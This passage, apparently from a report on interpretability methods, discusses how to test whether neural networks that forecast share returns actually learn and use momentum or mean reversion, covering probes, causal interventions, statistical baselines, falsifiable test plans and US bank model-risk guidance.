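Their map of which parts of a chart matter most is less useful for testing momentum, because it measures the size of the forecast's response but not its direction. Measuring the direction would mean changing one day's return, redrawing the chart and comparing the forecasts. The changes would have to be fairly large, or their effects averaged over many charts, since a small change often leaves the same 1,000 neighbours and therefore exactly the same forecast.

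### Regressing forecasts on known signals

Researchers can also regress the forecasts themselves on known signals. Across shares on a given day, the regression might be

forecast = a + b₁ × momentum + b₂ × past week's return + b₃ × volatility + remainder

If a model uses momentum, the coefficient on momentum, b₁, should be positive even when the regression includes the other two signals. Jiang, Kelly and Xiu ran this kind of regression in 2023 on a network that forecasts returns from chart images. According to Chen, Liu and colleagues, standard measures of price, risk and liquidity together explained only about 10% of the variation in the network's forecasts across shares.

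Some of the 90% of forecast variation that the known signals don't explain may be noise from training rather than a newly discovered pattern. If forecasts from two networks trained with different random seeds had a correlation of 0.5, only about half of the variation would be reproducible, and the known signals would explain about 20% of that half. The rest of the reproducible half could still include nonlinear versions of the same signals.

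The remainder of the forecast also has to predict returns. If a forecast were 10% momentum and 90% noise, all of its success would come from momentum. Researchers can check by regressing later returns on the explained part and the remainder. Chen, Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on portfolio returns. They rebuilt the chart network of Jiang, Kelly and Xiu, whose equal-weighted portfolio earned 61% a year. After they controlled for their own two chart models and standard factors, 3.7% was left, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their fine-tuned model kept 41% of its 85% after the equivalent test. This is good evidence of something beyond the listed factors, but the test doesn't identify what it is.

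### How a model adapts to new tasks

The orbit model built by Vafa and colleagues, which produced nonsensical forces after fine-tuning, had predicted planetary positions with an R² above 0.9999. Force was one example of a broader test, which they call an inductive bias probe. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when it extrapolates from a few examples. The test takes four steps:

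1. Choose the state that a correct model would use. For orbits, this is the relative position, relative velocity and mass of each body.
2. Create many small artificial tasks whose answers depend only on that state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each task.
4. Give all the copies new inputs, and check whether inputs with the same state receive the same answers and inputs with different states receive different ones.

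When there are only a few possible states and the answers are yes or no, two scores summarise the result:

R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

Vafa and colleagues score how well a model respects the state and how well it distinguishes one state from another, and they rescale both scores so that 0 means an uninformative model and 1 a perfect one. Both scores are necessary because a model that outputs yes for every input respects the state perfectly but never distinguishes between states.

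The orbit test used 100 tasks with 100 examples each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. Another test used transformers trained on the board game Othello, where the state is the position of all the pieces. Training on Othello games left R-IB almost unchanged compared with an untrained network (0.70 against 0.71) and lowered D-IB from 0.84 to 0.62. The trained networks tended to treat different boards alike when those boards allowed the same next moves, so they had retained the information needed to predict the next move but not the full board.

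### Replies to the orbit test

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that fine-tuning destroyed what the orbit model had learned. They repeated the experiment and fitted a linear probe to the frozen model. The probe's force predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true values in new conditions, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw inputs and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning weakened the model's encoding of speed and distance but not of mass. They partly blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

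Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a simulated supernova that the models predicted poorly, the probe's correlation with the true energy was at most about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised it to 0.71, apparently because the model learned to predict the energy during fine-tuning.

This is a serious objection to using full fine-tuning alone, but the probe doesn't show that the model computes orbits from forces. Liu and colleagues could also read force with an R² of about 0.9 from a transformer that used 100 past positions and appeared to fit ellipses. With only two past positions, the R² for force rose to 0.999, while the parameters of the ellipse became harder to read. The 100-position version still forecast better, so choosing a model by forecast accuracy would have favoured the ellipses over Newton's law. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider show more directly that being able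 to read a state from a model doesn't guarantee that the model predicts the state's changes well. They added noise to the true equations of motion but left the encoding perfect, and probes still recovered the state perfectly while control of the system got worse.

Liu and colleagues trace part of the original failure to the input format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. Its learned map of positions had an R² of only 0.86, which was too imprecise for calculating forces. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that design matters. In that study, each model had 25 force labels per orbit and the same number of training updates. A plain model's predicted force directions had an average cosine of 0.34 with the true ones, where 1 is perfect. Expressing positions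 relative to the star and training the latent state to change consistently over time raised this to 0.54. The predictions were still far from Newton's law, and the result comes from a single pretraining run.

In an earlier study, Vafa and colleagues examined a transformer trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The model's routes sometimes included impossible turns, and a map reconstructed from them looked incoherent. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same model. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, changing the model's internal position to an intersection next to the destination made it finish the route as if it were there. The impossible turns came mostly from overlapping representations of different intersections, which the model confused on long, unfamiliar routes. A model that forecasts wrongly may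 therefore have learned the right pattern but applied it badly.

### A version for mean reversion

A similar test for mean reversion could use simulated prices that follow the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck equation. The state would consist of the speed of reversion and the gap between the price and its typical level. Researchers could create each task by dividing the gap into five bands and giving each band a random yes-or-no label. For each of 100 such tasks, they would train a separate copy of the model on 100 labelled histories.

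The most useful comparisons are between histories with the same gap but different recent trends. For example, one price might have risen to 2% above its typical level, while another has fallen to 2% above it from 5%. A model that organises histories by the gap should treat these two alike, but one that organises them by trend should not. Researchers also need pairs with the same recent trend but different gaps.

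The criticism from Internò and colleagues suggests two precautions. The small tasks should include a wide range of price levels and speeds of reversion, so that the copies can't succeed by ignoring either. Researchers should also run each task twice, once with full fine-tuning and once with only a new readout on the frozen model. If a pattern appears only after full fine-tuning, the model may have learned it during the test. Comparisons with an untrained network and one trained on random walks of the same volatility would show how much of the pattern comes from the architecture or from training on price series in general.

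The Othello result suggests another check. A price that is 2% above its level and reverts at 0.1 per day has almost the same expected fall tomorrow, about 0.2%, as a price that is 4% above its level and reverts at 0.05. But over 20 days, the expected falls are 1.7% and 2.5%. A model trained only to forecast tomorrow gains little accuracy by distinguishing the two, so merging them would not show that it had failed to learn mean reversion. Evaluators should therefore score such pairs separately, unless the model was trained to forecast the longer horizon.

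Researchers could run the same test on a model trained on real prices if the simulated histories resemble its training data. Otherwise the model might fail because the histories are unfamiliar, as the taxi model did when it lost track of its location on an unfamiliar route.

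## Proposed standards, and a test plan for one claim

Researchers can test whether a latent state contains a pattern, whether the forecasts depend on that pattern, and whether they behave as it predicts. These tests don't settle how many of them a model must pass before we can say it represents momentum. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers have proposed several standards, mostly for language models, but disagree about what to require.

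### Information, use and the possibility of error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for saying that a model's internal states represent a property, with a test for each. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks rather than a strict definition.

| Criterion | Test | What it would mean for momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A probe predicts the property on new inputs | The past year's return can be read from the state for new dates and shares |
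| Use | Removing the information, and nothing else, makes the output worse in an expected way | Forecasts no longer favour past winners over past losers |
| Misrepresentation | Correcting a wrong state, and changing nothing else, improves the output | Forecasts improve when a false momentum signal is corrected |

The phrase "in an expected way" matters. A language model should follow "the man with the children" with "is" rather than "are". If we remove the information about singular and plural, the two verbs should become about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, its output has changed for some other reason. Similarly, if removing momentum lowers every share's forecast by the same amount, the forecasts may get worse, but the model will still rank past winners as it did before.

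Harding suggests checking that nothing else has changed by running probes for other properties before and after the edit. The edit should also succeed when measured by several probes for the property itself, because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the state.

The third criterion is the most disputed. Harding includes it because a representation that helps explain a model's successes should also help explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own, so a test for representation doesn't need to include error.

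*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person wearing glasses that flip the image. The person may reach left for an object on the right, although the brain receives as much information about the object's position as before. Similarly, a latent state that recorded momentum with the wrong sign would get a perfect probe score, because the probe could use a negative weight.

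Baker and colleagues sort definitions of representation into three levels: states that carry information, states that carry it in a usable form, and states that the system uses. Different research projects need different definitions, so they don't consider the later levels more correct. Someone choosing an encoder for a new task may only need to know what its states contain, but someone who says that a model's forecasts depend on momentum has to show that the model uses its representation of momentum to make them.

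### What a false momentum signal would be

Suppose the claim is that a latent direction encodes a share's return over the past year. If the state indicates a high past return for a share whose return was average, it misrepresents momentum, and the forecast is too high as a result. If the share did rise over the year and then unexpectedly fell, the state was correct even though the forecast was wrong.

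The claim could instead be that the direction encodes how strongly returns currently persist. A high reading in a market without persistence would then misrepresent that market, even if the state recorded every past return correctly. A clean test of this version needs a simulated market.

A direction that mixes trend with volatility can easily give a false signal. Suppose both are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the reading is 0.8 × trend − 0.4 × volatility, and the forecast is 0.05 times the reading. An unusually calm share with a trend of 0 and a volatility of −2 has a reading of 0.8, so its forecast is 0.04 even though it has no trend. Setting the reading to 0 would remove this error.

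Showing that such corrections improve real forecasts takes a lot of data. Suppose each correction removes a false forecast of 0.5% for the next month, and a share's actual return varies around zero with a standard deviation of 10%. The squared error falls by 0.25 on average, but the change for a single share has a standard deviation of 10. Reaching a t-statistic of 2 would take about 6,400 independent cases, and more in practice because shares move together. In a simulated market, researchers can compare the forecast with the true expected return, which avoids this noise.

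### Coherence and uniformity

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for saying that a language model has something like beliefs. Its internal representation of truth should be accurate where we expect the model to know the answer, coherent across related statements, uniform across subjects, and used to produce the output. Each condition can be met to a degree. Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's third criterion redundant here, because anything that represents truth can label a false statement as true.

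Their earlier work shows why accuracy isn't enough. Probes that recognised true statements with over 80% accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% on sentences containing "not", even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had learned something that coincided with truth in the original data.

Coherence and uniformity suggest useful checks for a momentum reading, even though it isn't a belief. Swapping a share's returns in two months of the past year changes neither its return nor its volatility over that year, so a reading of the past year's return should stay the same. If researchers reverse the sign of every return, that reading should reverse too, whereas a reading based on volatility would not.

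Uniformity means that the same direction, with the same weights, works for energy and technology shares and in calm and turbulent markets.

### Making the claim falsifiable

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that a vivid picture can make people feel they understand a network whether or not it shows what the network does. They advise being more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it seems. They also show how to strengthen a vague hypothesis step by step until it predicts the size of an effect and it is clear which result would favour a rival explanation.

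Ray's reading of the ARTEMIS drift profile could go through similar steps:

1. "The latent dynamics reflect momentum followed by mean reversion." This doesn't say what result would count against it.
2. "The drift norm peaks in the middle of the window." This could be false, but a clock in the model could also make it true.
3. "Measured in price, the drift continues the earlier movement in the first half of the window and reverses it in the second." This predicts a sign.
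4. "That change of sign is larger than in untrained networks and disappears when the model trains on returns with random signs. If it comes from the clock, it will remain." This also says what the main rival explanation predicts.

According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), testing such a claim requires a stable part of the model to intervene on, a prediction of what the intervention will do, and clear criteria for success. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for setting numerical pass marks before the analysis, so that nobody can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one.

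Preregistration, which means recording the plan before running the test, still allows exploration. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that researchers label exploratory work and disclose their pilot tests. In a search for momentum, these disclosures would show how many latent directions, horizons and candidate patterns the researchers tried.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

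*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard methods of the time found activity related to social emotions, because they did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper argues that explanations of neural networks are also statistical estimates, and that researchers should report the uncertainty of these explanations and test them against specific alternatives.

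One alternative is that the explanation comes from a network with random weights. If B random networks go through the same analysis, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

The paper applies this test to BERT, a language model, using probes that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random versions of the model. Probes for the locations of places in another language model passed the test, doing significantly better on the final layers than on the same layers with random weights. Much of that information was already present before the first layer, where the probe's R² was about 0.45.

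According to the paper, the deeper problem is that incompatible explanations can fit equally well, and a low p-value can't solve it. Its example is a network that copies an input of 0 or 1 to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. If we switch off either node, the other still produces the right output, so "the network works through A" and "the network works through B" both pass this test, however much data we collect.

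A different intervention separates them. With an input of 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1, which the explanation based on B alone can't predict. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation based on A alone. The paper says researchers should report every explanation that still fits until they have run such a test. If a latent direction matches nine-month and 12-month momentum equally well, for example, they should name both.

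### What "interpretable" can mean

These standards may seem too strict to someone who uses "interpretable" to mean only that a model's internal states are easier to think about. Zachary Lipton distinguished several meanings of the word in a 2018 article. A model can be transparent because a person can follow the whole calculation, because each part has an intuitive meaning, or because people understand how the training algorithm behaves. A model can also be called interpretable because its results can be explained afterward, for example with pictures or words, though such explanations may not show how it works.

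The two-number model is transparent in the first sense, since a person can calculate its forecast by hand. ARTEMIS uses a stochastic differential equation but isn't transparent in that sense, because neural networks compute the equation's drift and diffusion.

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use inherently readable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation can't match a black box perfectly, because it would then be the same model, and on structured data readable models often perform about as well. In finance, the natural comparison is a regression on past returns, such as Safari and Schmidhuber's equation, in which one coefficient measures whether weak trends continue. If a network can't beat that regression, there is little reason to search its latent state for momentum.

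*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) also treats interpretability as something to build into a model. It argues that once we fix the premises, interpretability is a formal property we can check mathematically or by experiment. The claim that people can predict what the model will do is a separate one that requires a user study to test.

A more pragmatic view judges a description by whether it helps with a task. A trader could use the drift norm as a warning signal if it reliably rises before large losses, whatever it represents. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) accept that such proxies can work, but argue that causal analysis helps show when they will keep working in new conditions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatic aim and exempts exploratory work from its framework. It also points out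 that researchers can make false discoveries with a measure of usefulness if they don't compare it with a suitable baseline.

The pragmatic view justifies saying that it helps to think of a curve as momentum. But saying "the model has learned momentum" implies something about how its forecasts will change when trends weaken, so that claim needs evidence about what the forecasts depend on.

### A test plan for 12-month momentum

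Joshi and colleagues match the wording of a claim to the evidence behind it. If a probe can predict from a layer's states whether a language model will refuse a request, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, they can claim that effect for the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the refusal mechanism. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes finer distinctions and notes that identifying a direction doesn't show how the network uses it.

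The same approach works for the claim "this latent direction encodes 12-month momentum". Suppose the network forecasts next month's returns on US shares relative to each other. Before the tests, the researchers define momentum in writing as each share's return from 252 to 22 trading days ago, relative to other shares. They predict that a higher reading along the direction will raise a share's forecast. They find the direction with a ridge probe on early data, freeze it and set a pass mark, such as an R² of 0.5 on later dates.

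The definition alone excludes some networks. Döbelt's network reads only 60 days of returns, which include 39 of the 231 days in the definition. If daily returns are independent and have equal variance, no linear probe could reach an R² above 39/231, or about 0.17.

The next step is to test whether the direction encodes momentum rather than volatility, sector, the latest month's return or momentum over a shorter horizon. A direction that encoded only the return in months 2 to 6 would still have a correlation of 0.67 with the return in months 2 to 12. To tell these horizons apart, researchers can regress the reading on the past 15 monthly returns. If the direction encodes twelve-month momentum, the weights should be positive and roughly equal for months 2 to 12 and near zero for the others. Researchers also have to decide in advance whether momentum shared by a whole sector counts, because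 controlling for sector may remove it.

They then repeat the analysis on untrained networks and on networks trained on returns with random signs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the latent state as a possible baseline. That baseline would suit a claim about a single latent coordinate, but it would not test anything here because a ridge probe on the whole state gives exactly the same score after any rotation.

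For the planted-pattern test, the researchers train new networks on three simulated markets. One has 12-month momentum, one has 12-month reversal, and in the third, volatility predicts returns but past returns don't. The past year's return may be readable from the network's state in all three, but the forecast should rise with that reading in the momentum market, fall with it in the reversal market and barely respond to it in the third. If the procedure can't detect planted momentum of realistic strength, its failure to find momentum in real data would mean little.

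In the causal test, the researchers add the same small amount to every daily return in the momentum period, which raises the past return without changing its volatility. Suppose this raises the forecast by 0.10 percentage points. They then repeat the change while holding the latent reading at its original value. If the forecast now rises by only 0.02 points, about 80% of the response depends on the chosen direction.

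*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues that only the part of an effect specific to the variable being tested counts, so the researchers also run the test with random directions, making changes of the same size. If holding the chosen direction fixed makes little difference, the claim about that direction has failed, though the network may still use momentum through another one.

Finally, the researchers repeat the procedure with new random seeds and on years not used to design the tests. If they train ten new networks and all ten pass, they can be 95% confident that at least 74% of such networks would. If the market shows little momentum in the new years, that wouldn't refute the claim about what the network encodes or uses, but it would undermine any claim that momentum makes the network's forecasts accurate.

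| Stage passed | Wording it permits | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| New dates | "This direction correlates with 12-month momentum" | The fit is below the pass mark |
| Rival quantities | "The correlation isn't explained by the rivals we tested" | The match disappears after controls, or the weights fit a shorter horizon |
| Null models | "Through training, this direction came to encode 12-month momentum" | Untrained networks, or networks trained on random signs, do as well |
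| Planted pattern | "This training method can find and use 12-month momentum" | Forecasts respond in the same way in all three markets |
| Causal test | "This network uses the direction to forecast from 12-month momentum" | The response has the wrong sign, or holding the direction fixed changes it no more than holding a random one fixed |
| New seeds and years | "Networks trained this way generally use 12-month momentum" | Most new networks fail |

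The planted-pattern stage tests the training method, so a network could pass the causal test without that stage. No stage justifies calling the direction "the momentum mechanism", since the network may have other routes from past returns to the forecast. Researchers who can't train many networks can still test new dates, rival quantities, untrained networks and the causal response without retraining.

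### What US bank regulators ask for

For 15 years, the main official guidance for US banks on checking their models was a Federal Reserve letter known as SR 11-7. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced it in April 2026.

Under the new guidance, checking a model's conceptual soundness means assessing and documenting its design, assumptions, data and testing. Examining the underlying theory may be important for some models, according to the guidance, while "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical for others. The passage doesn't specify which measures to use, so banks must decide whether a plot of a latent state is enough. The guidance also recommends comparing forecasts with outcomes and having independent experts challenge the model.

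These recommendations are not binding, and regulators expect them to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative and agentic AI, such as chatbots, but cover other AI models, so they would normally apply to a network that a bank uses to forecast returns.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), two researchers at Barclays, proposed a broader role for interpretability. They suggest using sparse autoencoders and interventions on the internal states of language models to help banks validate the models and comply with regulations. The new guidance does not cover language models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the other two regulators, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators plan to ask for public information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic models.
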